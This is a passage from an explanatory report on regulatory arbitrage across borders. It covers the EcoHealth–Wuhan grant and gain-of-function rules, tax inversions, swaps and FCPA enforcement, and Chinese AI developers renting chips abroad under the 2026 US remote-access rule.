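| August 2022 | The NIH ends the Wuhan subaward because the institute has not supplied its records |
| September 2023 | The US health department bars the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years |
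| May 2024 | The department suspends EcoHealth's funding and proposes to debar it |
| January 2025 | The department debars EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years |

The grant began on 1 June 2014, more than four months before the pause, with a first-year award of $666,442, according to federal records cited in Popular Rationalism's *MORENS GUILTY*, a newsletter article highly critical of the NIH. EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute had been studying bat viruses together since about 2005.

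The pause also covered federal money spent abroad, so an American team whose project had stopped couldn't restart it by sending the same grant to China.

In 2016 NIH staff questioned whether EcoHealth's plans fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they didn't, partly because nobody had shown that the bat viruses involved could infect people. The NIH agreed, on the condition that the researchers stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. The same argument would have worked for an American laboratory, so if the NIH was too lenient, it was not because the work was abroad.

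The evidence can't exclude a weaker version of the claim. The pause did not apply to Chinese money, so an American scientist with a halted project could have encouraged a colleague in Wuhan to continue it with a Chinese grant. No document released so far shows anyone doing this. A proper test would compare Chinese research before and after 2014 on the three groups of viruses covered by the pause with research over the same period on similar viruses that it didn't cover.

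### Why EcoHealth worked with Wuhan

EcoHealth had an obvious scientific reason to choose a Chinese partner. It wanted to study coronaviruses in bats in southern China, and the Wuhan institute had the samples and years of experience with them.

Drafts of the DARPA proposal, which the campaign group US Right to Know obtained through public-records requests, suggest another reason. One draft presented the lower biosafety level used in Wuhan as making the work highly cost-effective. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina and a partner in the proposal, warned in a comment that this would alarm American researchers. Daszak wrote in another comment that he wanted to stress the American side of the team to reassure DARPA, and that many of the tests could also be done in Wuhan once the money arrived.

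These comments are the best evidence of regulatory arbitrage in the case, because they connect the location to cheaper safety precautions. But they were made on a draft in 2018, after the pause had ended, and they concern biosafety standards rather than the funding rule. The proposal assigned much of the most sensitive work to North Carolina, and one of DARPA's objections was that it lacked a proper plan for gain-of-function risks. EcoHealth says it didn't do the work because it didn't receive the money.

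The health department's inspector general audited EcoHealth's NIH funding in January 2023. According to Lyons-Weiler's *FAUCI SUMMONED*, a polemic against the former NIH official Anthony Fauci, the audit covered about $8 million in awards, of which about $1.8 million went to eight subaward recipients, including one in Wuhan. The auditors faulted both EcoHealth and the NIH. EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late, and the NIH concluded that an experiment described in EcoHealth's reports had exceeded the agreed limit on viral growth and that EcoHealth had not immediately notified the agency, as required. EcoHealth said the NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file the late report, but the health department later said it had found no evidence of this.

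The audit covered monitoring and spending, so it doesn't explain why EcoHealth chose its partners. The criminal case against David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, doesn't explain it either. Etzel (2026) reports in *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy* that Morens pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said that after the NIH terminated the grant in 2020, he and others moved discussions of it to his personal email to avoid public-records requests. The Wuhan work had begun six years before the termination.

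The Wuhan institute received about $600,000 from the grant over five years. That was all the NIH could threaten to take away, and the institute also had Chinese government money. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that after the pandemic began, the institute refused to co-operate with EcoHealth, and investigators couldn't retrieve records of the research. EcoHealth depended far more heavily on American grants, so the debarment hurt it much more than the institute.

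The origin of COVID-19 is a separate question and remains unresolved, with American intelligence agencies divided and mostly holding their views with low confidence.

### The dispute over the definition

Fauci, who led the NIH institute that funded EcoHealth, told the Senate in May 2021 that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, was using a different definition of the term and replied that altered bat viruses in the funded experiments had acquired enhanced properties.

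The 2017 review system covered only enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These were germs that were likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, and that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful. The funding agency decided which proposals might produce such a germ and sent those to a committee at the health department. The NIH decided that EcoHealth's work would not produce one, so the committee never reviewed it. Fauci told congressional investigators in a 2024 interview that he had meant this regulatory definition when he spoke of gain-of-function research.

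Critics answer that a virus has gained a function if it grows better or causes worse disease after scientists alter it, whatever the regulation calls it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* and a House subcommittee both describe the Wuhan work as gain-of-function research. Lawrence Tabak, then the NIH's second-in-command, told Congress in May 2024 that the NIH had funded such research in Wuhan, in the generic sense of the term. He added that this sense covers research that many laboratories do without special regulation.

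So the broad description is hard to deny, and Fauci's statement was misleading to anyone who didn't know the regulatory meaning. It is less clear whether the NIH misapplied its own rule. That depended on what experts could reasonably have expected before the experiment, so a surprising result doesn't settle it. But the rule left the first decision to the agency that wanted to fund the work, and EcoHealth supplied much of the information. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Fauci invoked his constitutional right not to testify and gave no further explanation (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026, *Fauci invokes the Fifth Amendment and declines to testify*).

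### Tighter conditions on American money

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that combined the review of dangerous pathogens with older rules on research that others could misuse. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

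The order told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and in countries without adequate oversight. Inside the United States, it only suspended federally funded work of this kind until a new policy was ready. In June 2025 the NIH extended both measures to collaborations it supported but did not fund, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

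The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars agencies from funding any study of a biological agent if the study has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and the consequences for society could be serious. A study that merely might produce one of these outcomes needs a review by a new independent body. Each year, the body can also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work raises no such concern.

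Location alone can now disqualify research abroad from federal funding, and officials can check where a laboratory is much more easily than they can predict what a virus will do. Agencies can't fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. Elsewhere abroad, they can fund research that could threaten public health or security only if they judge that the foreign institution meets American safety standards. If China is a country of concern, as the White House's statements imply, the rules would bar a grant like EcoHealth's even if everyone agreed that the experiments were harmless.

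An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Each grant must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that a false certification could therefore expose an institution to a fraud claim under the False Claims Act.

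Scientists disagree about the new definition. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, welcomes the definition's flexibility because no list of experiments can cover everything a laboratory might try. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that others who favour regulation fear the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an official at the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

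Much of the policy still lacked detailed instructions in late 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish them. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries as late as 16 November, still told researchers to watch for the NIH's guidance. Projects the NIH had flagged remained paused in the meantime, as its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had said they would.

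### The end of foreign subawards

The NIH has also changed how it pays foreign laboratories, whatever they study. On 1 May 2025 it stopped making new awards that included foreign subawards. *NIH Publishes New Funding Opportunity for Collaborative International Research Projects* (Seger, 2026) describes the replacement for these awards, which accepted applications for due dates from 25 May 2026. An American institution must still lead the project, but each foreign partner gets a separate, linked award. In the malaria example, the laboratory in Ghana would now answer directly to the NIH for its $80,000.

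That fixes one weakness of the Wuhan arrangement, but the university in Ohio loses its power to withhold payment. Universities used to do much of the routine checking, some far more carefully than others. The Economist quotes Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, who doubts that the NIH has the investigators or the enforcement powers to take over. An NIH programme officer told the magazine that applicants were playing down or hiding foreign involvement to avoid the new system. If that is common, the NIH will know less about work abroad than before.

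The NIH averaged 2,040 grants with a foreign component a year from 2022 to 2024, and 38% fewer in 2025 and 2026. General cuts explain some of the drop, but at the National Institute on Aging, grants with a foreign component fell by 49% and domestic grants by only 11%. Little of the lost research involved dangerous viruses. One researcher had to end an HIV-prevention trial among pregnant and breastfeeding women in South Africa after the NIH withdrew her international funding. Participants lost access to a preventive drug, and two who stopped taking it became infected. One of them passed the virus to her baby. A separate dispute between the US and South African governments also kept money from projects there.

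### Money the rules can't follow

Like the 2001 limits on stem-cell funding, these rules mostly don't cover research done without federal money. A Chinese laboratory with a Chinese grant can ignore them. So can an American company that takes no federal research money, unless it handles germs or toxins listed under a separate federal law. The government concedes in a footnote to the July 2026 policy that stopping all such work by American organisations would require new legislation. Executive Order 14292 had called for a strategy on privately funded research, but the new policy leaves the problem to a working group.

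The policy does give the government some influence over privately funded research at universities. An institution that accepts any federal funding for life sciences must look for dangerous gain-of-function research paid for by others and report it every year, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar checks, although failing to do so could count against them if they later apply for federal money.

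The US Treasury has proposed a rule that would bar Americans from certain investments in foreign companies that use biology to produce or enhance export-controlled germs and toxins, or new ones with similar effects, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The existing investment rules concern China, and the law behind the proposal extends some provisions to five other countries, including Iran and Russia. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) notes that the rule would not cover licensing agreements between American and Chinese drug companies. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026. Because the rule is about investments, it would probably miss a donation to a university laboratory, and it couldn't apply to a grant from the Chinese government.

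### A Dutch export licence for a scientific paper

The Netherlands has used a means of control that doesn't depend on who paid for the research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to publish an NIH-funded study of how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. An American advisory board first asked that the paper omit key details, then dropped its objection in March 2012.

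EU export controls cover some technical knowledge as well as goods, and Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to the journal *Science* in the United States was an export that needed a licence. Fouchier disagreed but applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, and the paper appeared in June.

Erasmus went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that neither exemption covered the paper. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work, because Erasmus had received its licence and so no longer had a legal interest in the answer.

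Export licensing can cover privately funded laboratories, which grant conditions do not. But the Dutch government applied it only after Fouchier had finished his experiment in Rotterdam and created the altered virus. Refusing the licence would have kept the paper from foreign readers without making the laboratory any safer. It might also have withheld little knowledge, since *Nature* had published a similar study by a University of Wisconsin team seven weeks before Fouchier's paper appeared.

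## Rules that follow a company or citizen abroad

Rules based on nationality cover a state's citizens and companies whoever pays for their work, whereas grant conditions bind only those who take the grant. A person's citizenship is usually easy to establish and hard to change. A company, however, can have its legal home in one country, its executives in another and its shareholders in many more, so a state that wants to regulate its companies abroad must first decide which companies count as its own.

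### Four tests of a company's nationality

The simplest test of a company's nationality is its place of incorporation, the country where it is registered. Anyone can check it, but a company can change it with paperwork, much as a shipowner changes a ship's flag. Hansen (2010), in *The Systemic Challenge of Corporate Investor Nationality*, calls incorporation alone an outdated test because it leaves out who controls the company and whether it does any business there.

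Many European countries looked instead at a company's real seat, the place where its managers run it from. According to Kersting (2002), the European Court of Justice cast doubt on this approach in its *Centros* decision. In that 1999 case, a Danish couple had registered a company in Britain, which required no minimum capital for such companies, but planned to do all its business in Denmark. The court held that Denmark couldn't refuse to register the company's Danish branch. A real seat is harder to move than a registration, but a company can relocate a few executives or hold its board meetings abroad.

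A state can also look at who owns the company, although a merger can quickly change that. Finally, it can regulate every company that lists shares on its stock exchanges, wherever the company comes from. A company can escape this test by delisting, but it then loses easy access to that exchange's investors. Governments often combine these tests. *Corporate National Identity*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that politics now matters alongside the law in deciding what counts as a national company.

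### Becoming foreign on paper

Until the end of 2017, the United States taxed American corporations on their worldwide income at 35%, but they could delay the tax on most foreign profits until they brought the money home. Foreign corporations paid American tax only on what they earned in the United States. In a tax inversion, an American company arranged for a foreign company to become its parent. Its shareholders swapped their shares for shares in the new parent, and its executives usually stayed where they were.

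The new structure made it easier to move profits out of the United States. Suppose the foreign parent lends its American subsidiary $10 billion at 5% interest. The subsidiary deducts the $500 million in annual interest from its taxable profits, which saves it $175 million at a 35% tax rate. If the parent's country taxes the interest at 12.5%, the parent pays $62.5 million, and the group's total tax bill falls by $112.5 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* estimates that profitable companies' worldwide tax expense fell by an average of $45 million in the year after they inverted.

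Around 2000, several American companies set up parent companies in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where they had almost no business. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that made the tax treatment of such moves depend on who owns the new parent, not just where it is incorporated. If the American company's former shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent, the parent is taxed as an American company. If they own between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign but the group loses some tax benefits. Below 60%, the law doesn't apply.

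If an American company worth A merges with a foreign company worth F entirely by exchanging shares, the American company's shareholders end up with A/(A + F) of the combined company. The table shows their stake when the American company is worth $60 billion.

| Value of foreign partner | American shareholders' stake | Treatment under the 2004 law |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 86% | American company |
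| $20 billion | 75% | Foreign company with reduced tax benefits |
| $50 billion | 55% | Foreign company, no penalty |

An American company therefore needed a partner worth more than a quarter as much as itself to get its shareholders' stake below 80%, and more than two-thirds as much to get it below 60%. In 2012 the manufacturer Eaton merged with Cooper, a smaller company incorporated in Ireland. Eaton's shareholders were to own 73% of the new Irish parent, and Eaton's American chairman was to run it. Cooper was itself a former American company that had inverted before the 2004 law and still had its headquarters in the United States (Marples and Gravelle, 2021, *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*).

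The law also exempted companies with "substantial business activities" in the new country, but left the Treasury to define the term. At first, a company qualified if it had 10% of its employees, assets and sales there. The insurance broker Aon and two drilling companies used the exemption to move to Britain. In 2012 the Treasury raised the threshold to 25% of employees, pay, assets and income, which few multinationals could meet in any one foreign country.

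### Pfizer and Allergan

The companies that announced plans to invert in 2014 had combined assets of $319 billion, more than all those that had inverted in the previous 30 years, according to *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017). That September the Treasury announced rules against several ways of manipulating the ownership test, such as paying shareholders an unusually large dividend to shrink the American company before a merger. The rules also made it harder for inverted companies to lend their untaxed foreign profits to the new parent. The drug company AbbVie dropped its $54 billion purchase of Shire, but Burger King went ahead with its move to Canada.

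In November 2015 Pfizer agreed to merge with Allergan, an Irish company. Pfizer's shareholders would own 56% of the combined company, below the 60% threshold. But Allergan had grown to that size largely by absorbing American companies. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury said it would ignore any part of a foreign company's value that came from using its own shares to take over American companies in the previous three years.

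The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness estimated that Pfizer's stake would have been about 70% under the new count. Pfizer's shareholders would have held 56 of every 100 shares in the combined company, and Allergan's 44. The new count would have ignored about 20 of Allergan's shares, leaving Pfizer's shareholders with 56 out of about 80, or 70%. The combined company would still have been Irish for tax purposes, but it would have faced the limits on using Pfizer's untaxed foreign profits, which had reached $73 billion by 2012.

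Pfizer and Allergan cancelled their merger two days after the Treasury acted. Pfizer (2016) said the Treasury's action had driven the decision, and the timing supports that explanation. Pfizer paid Allergan $150 million for its expenses.

In 2017 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because the Treasury hadn't given the public notice and a chance to comment. A&O Shearman's *Texas Federal District Court Invalidates IRS Regulations Limiting Inversion Transactions* (2017) explains that the court accepted the government's authority to make such a rule. The Treasury issued a final version in July 2018.

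Congress had meanwhile cut the corporate tax rate to 21% and made leaving more expensive. Companies owed a one-off tax on their past foreign profits, at 15.5% for profits held in cash and 8% for the rest, but any company that inverted within the next ten years would owe 35% instead. On $10 billion held in cash, that is an extra $1.95 billion.

The Treasury's rules probably did more than the tax cut to stop inversions. The value of American businesses bought by Irish companies fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017, before the lower rate took effect. A few very large deals can distort these totals, and not every purchase was an inversion. Still, the rules seem to have mostly contained inversions before the tax cut, which Congress had other reasons to make.

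The rules didn't bring back the profits that companies had already moved. Treasury & Risk (2018) reported that most firms still kept valuable intellectual property, such as patents, in low-tax countries. By contrast, Bloomberg Tax's *Global Tax Deal Boosts US Allure for Companies Weighing a Move* (2026) reports that some foreign multinationals are considering moving their parent companies to the United States, partly because a new international deal exempts American businesses from key parts of a 15% global minimum tax.

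### The missing guarantee

American banks found a much cheaper way to escape new rules on swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments. For example, a bank might pay a pension fund a fixed interest rate for ten years and receive a variable rate in return. Some swaps work like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. In 2008 the American insurer AIG needed a rescue that reached $182 billion after losses on trades made by its London office.

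The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required dealers to report their swaps and to trade the most common kinds on open platforms. It applied to activities abroad that had a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce. In 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued guidance interpreting that phrase. The guidance covered a bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed the affiliate's trades. Nearly all swaps had such a guarantee at the time, so the guidance seemed likely to cover most of the business.

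However, only an explicit promise counted as a guarantee. The banks removed the promise from their contracts, and the affiliates' trades with non-American clients fell outside most of the CFTC's rules. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, Reuters, 2015) cites a lawyer's estimate that the five biggest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014.

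The monthly volume recorded for American banks in the market for euro interest-rate swaps between dealers fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. Some American swaps markets lost 95% of their volume in under two years. The banks were still trading about as much as before, but their London affiliates were now counted as European in the data. These figures cover particular markets and don't show what share of all swaps left American oversight.

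Bank executives said they were responding to pressure from abroad. European trading platforms had begun to turn American banks away to avoid the CFTC's rules, and foreign clients were threatening to use other banks. Whether or not that pressure was the motive, the rule very probably led the banks to stop guaranteeing their affiliates, because they had little other reason to do so.

The banks also argued that removing the guarantees made the United States safer. A trade association memo described in Treasury & Risk (2014) said American parents no longer had to cover their affiliates' obligations, and that the affiliates had their own capital and local supervisors. ISDA, the swaps industry's trade body, added in *A decent weekend. Not much going on…* (2014) that rules on the main risks would differ little between major countries.

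Critics doubted that a bank would let its London affiliate fail. Better Markets (2014), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned that American taxpayers could still bear future losses. The prices of the new contracts give the critics some support. Clients who had lost the parent's backing should have demanded better terms, but investors told Charles Levinson that prices hardly changed. Clients may also have had little choice, since JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

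The move shifted activity outside the CFTC's rules, though nobody has shown that it caused harm. The Federal Reserve still supervised the banks' worldwide operations, and the affiliates still had to report their trades.

The CFTC had already closed one gap in November 2013, when it said its rules applied to trades arranged by staff in the United States, even if the bank recorded them abroad (Treasury & Risk, *Wall Street Bid on Cross-Border Swaps Quashed*, 2013). In 2015 its new chairman, Timothy Massad, proposed covering foreign affiliates whose results appear in the American parent's consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. To escape that test, a bank would have to give up control of the affiliate, and probably much of its profit, rather than just remove the guarantee from a contract.

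Massad's test applied only to the collateral that parties must set aside for certain swaps. *Double standards*, an article on the proposal, pointed out that the affiliates could still avoid the CFTC's other rules. The agency adopted the collateral rule in 2016. In 2020 it extended some other requirements to large foreign subsidiaries without guarantees, but exempted most of those owned by banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. It also withdrew the 2013 advice on trades arranged in the United States. Competition was only part of the reason for this retreat, because the CFTC also argued that it should defer more to foreign regulators.

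### Bribes paid abroad

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. Congress passed it after more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments totaling over $300 million. The act applies several tests of nationality, covering American citizens and residents, companies incorporated or based mainly in the United States, and foreign companies with shares listed there.

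An American company that reincorporates in Bermuda stays under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act if it keeps its headquarters or stock listing in the United States. Even if it moves both, its American executives remain personally subject to the act.

A foreign company can leave by delisting, but it stays liable for what it did before. In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens, then listed in New York, paid $800 million to settle American charges over bribes in many countries. Siemens delisted in 2014, saying little of its share trading took place in New York.

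American companies complained, with some reason, that the act handed contracts to foreign rivals. Germany, for example, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until the late 1990s. The economist James Hines found in 1995 that American business activity in the more corrupt countries had fallen after 1977. But the economist Shang-Jin Wei found that American investors avoided corrupt countries no more than investors from other rich countries did. Both measured business activity and could not observe bribes, so their figures can't distinguish a company that left a corrupt country to obey the law from one that lost business to a rival that paid bribes.

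The United States responded to the complaint by pressing other governments to adopt similar laws. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and several others signed a convention requiring each country to criminalize bribing foreign officials, though China and India still haven't joined. Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra, a business scholar, found in 2008 that investors from the countries that adopted the convention then invested less in corrupt countries. The FCPA had already bound American investors for two decades, but they too pulled back only after the convention was in place. His results suggest that the American law worked better once competitors faced similar rules.

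The convention forbids letting national economic interests influence decisions about whether to investigate or prosecute. On 10 February 2025 President Trump paused most FCPA enforcement for 180 days, citing "American economic competitiveness" among other reasons (order quoted in Katten's *Updated FCPA Guidance*). The Justice Department ended the pause early, on 9 June, with guidelines that favour cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American companies. Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week that the department had closed half of its existing foreign bribery cases.

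Prosecutions have continued on a smaller scale. The Justice Department charged the voting-machine company Smartmatic and reached a settlement with Comcel, a Guatemalan phone company, according to the American law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan excluded foreign corruption from a programme that lets companies avoid prosecution, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), started no new cases in the year covered by Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Radical Compliance's *No, the FCPA Is Not ‘Back’* cites the Justice Department's 2026 budget proposal as a sign that enforcement would stay weak.

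This was a partial rollback, even though Congress hadn't changed the law and no company had to leave. The FCPA is much harder to escape through paperwork than the swaps rule was, but it deters bribery only if companies expect prosecutors to use it.

Other countries can make up for some of the lost enforcement. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-bribery task force in March 2025, and an American company with enough business in one of those countries can face charges there. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery case, so the next administration could still prosecute a company that pays a bribe in 2026.

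## AI companies that have moved training or headquarters

Chinese companies have trained some of their most advanced AI models in other countries, and one Chinese start-up moved its headquarters to Singapore before selling itself to Meta. Neither case involved a developer moving its training to escape a safety rule. The relevant American and Chinese rules controlled who could obtain chips, investment or technology, not what a model could do.

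### Renting chips in South-East Asia

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Chinese developers want those chips for training large models, so controlling the supply gives the United States leverage over them. In April 2025 the Trump administration also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

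Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then did more of their training in South-East Asia, according to two unnamed people quoted in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a 2025 Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times. Typically, a non-Chinese company owns the chips and runs the data centre, often in Singapore or the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, and the Chinese developer leases them. The developer's engineers can stay in Hangzhou or Beijing, send their code and data over the internet, and download the finished model.

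In the earlier formula, C is the cost of using weaker chips at home, and M is low because the developer moves neither staff nor machines. But a Chinese rule bars companies from sending private data abroad, so a developer that adapts a model to a Chinese client's own records has to do that work in China.

American export controls very probably caused the move offshore. The Irish Times reported that offshore training rose steadily after the H20 restriction, and that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was still training in China. DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, so it had less reason to go abroad.

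That may have changed since. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had built their latest models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States bars exports of these chips to China, so the developers would have had to rent or smuggle them. DePue's finding doesn't show which they did.

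Nobody outside these companies knows exactly how much computing power they rent. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts it at about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third. Frontier training requires large clusters, and rented chips tend to be in them, so they make up a larger share of the computing power suitable for frontier training. ChinaTalk estimates that share at a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It describes its figures as illustrative.

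### Why renting seemed lawful

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tightened its rules to bar exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. As Liu (2026) points out in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, a Chinese company therefore couldn't simply have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. But the rule didn't specify whether a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to a Chinese customer.

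In 2009, long before anyone trained a large language model, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS (2014) restated that view in an opinion on cloud software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that these opinions answered questions about particular facts and were never a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

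In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that would have restricted such leases. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A Singapore data centre operator told the Financial Times that training there was "all legally compliant".

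### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed course with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau released the rule a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, he had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

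Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

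A data centre in Japan with 2,000 H100 chips could rent all of them to a Korean carmaker, but it would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is

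1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the number of H100s that reaches the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for the newer B200, which scores 36,000, and finds that 334 are enough to exceed the limit.

A cluster of 758 chips is very small by the standards of frontier training. Meta used about 31 million hours of H100 time to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. On that cluster, the same job would take more than four and a half years. An operator can't get around the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

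The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must check who a data centre's customers are, and if the operator won't identify them, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

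The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from that requirement if their suppliers report the shipments.

The rule does not cover chips that never leave the United States, so a Chinese developer that loses its lease in Johor could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with this.

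### Doubts about the legal authority

The Bureau may have gone further than the law allows. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote use of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican who introduced the Senate version, said that under current law the Bureau "has no authority to require a license" for such access, and a company challenging the rule in court could quote him.

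The Bureau probably has a stronger case for requiring licences for new shipments. It has long made licensing decisions based on who will use an item and for what, and a chip shipped to Johor is plainly an export. The case is weaker when a Malaysian company already owns the chip, leaves it in the same rack and rents it to a different customer. WilmerHale sees the rule as a significant exception to the older advice if it regulates the rental service itself.

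The Bureau also claims that some of the old leases were never lawful. It says the 2023 wording "for an entity" already covered data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Bureau's advice that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's statements about past deployments contestable. If the Bureau is right, the largest leases, in which one Chinese company takes most of a site, may have been illegal even though the data centres' owners thought otherwise.

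### How much training it could stop

The rule seems to have affected Chinese developers' plans almost at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of the company's models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. At the beginning of November, Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

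ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule blocks, the growth of Chinese computing power for frontier training will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would therefore delay it by five or six months. Chinese models might be delayed by less, since their developers can also learn from the outputs of American models.

The result depends heavily on enforcement. The rule exempts computing power used only to rank or suggest content or products, as TikTok does with videos. According to ChinaTalk, one company, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites. An inspector would have to establish whether identical chips were being used to recommend videos or to train a language model. Intermediaries can also hide the real customer, and American prosecutors are already investigating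 Megaspeed.

The host countries matter too. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). It would lose a lot if Chinese tenants left, but more if Nvidia's chips stopped arriving. Two days after the Bureau released the rule, Malaysia said its data centres must comply (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The Bureau has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

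China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Lau expects Chinese companies to depend on Chinese chips in the long run. If those chips become good enough, the United States will lose this means of control, and a developer in Hangzhou will not need to rent computing capacity in Johor.

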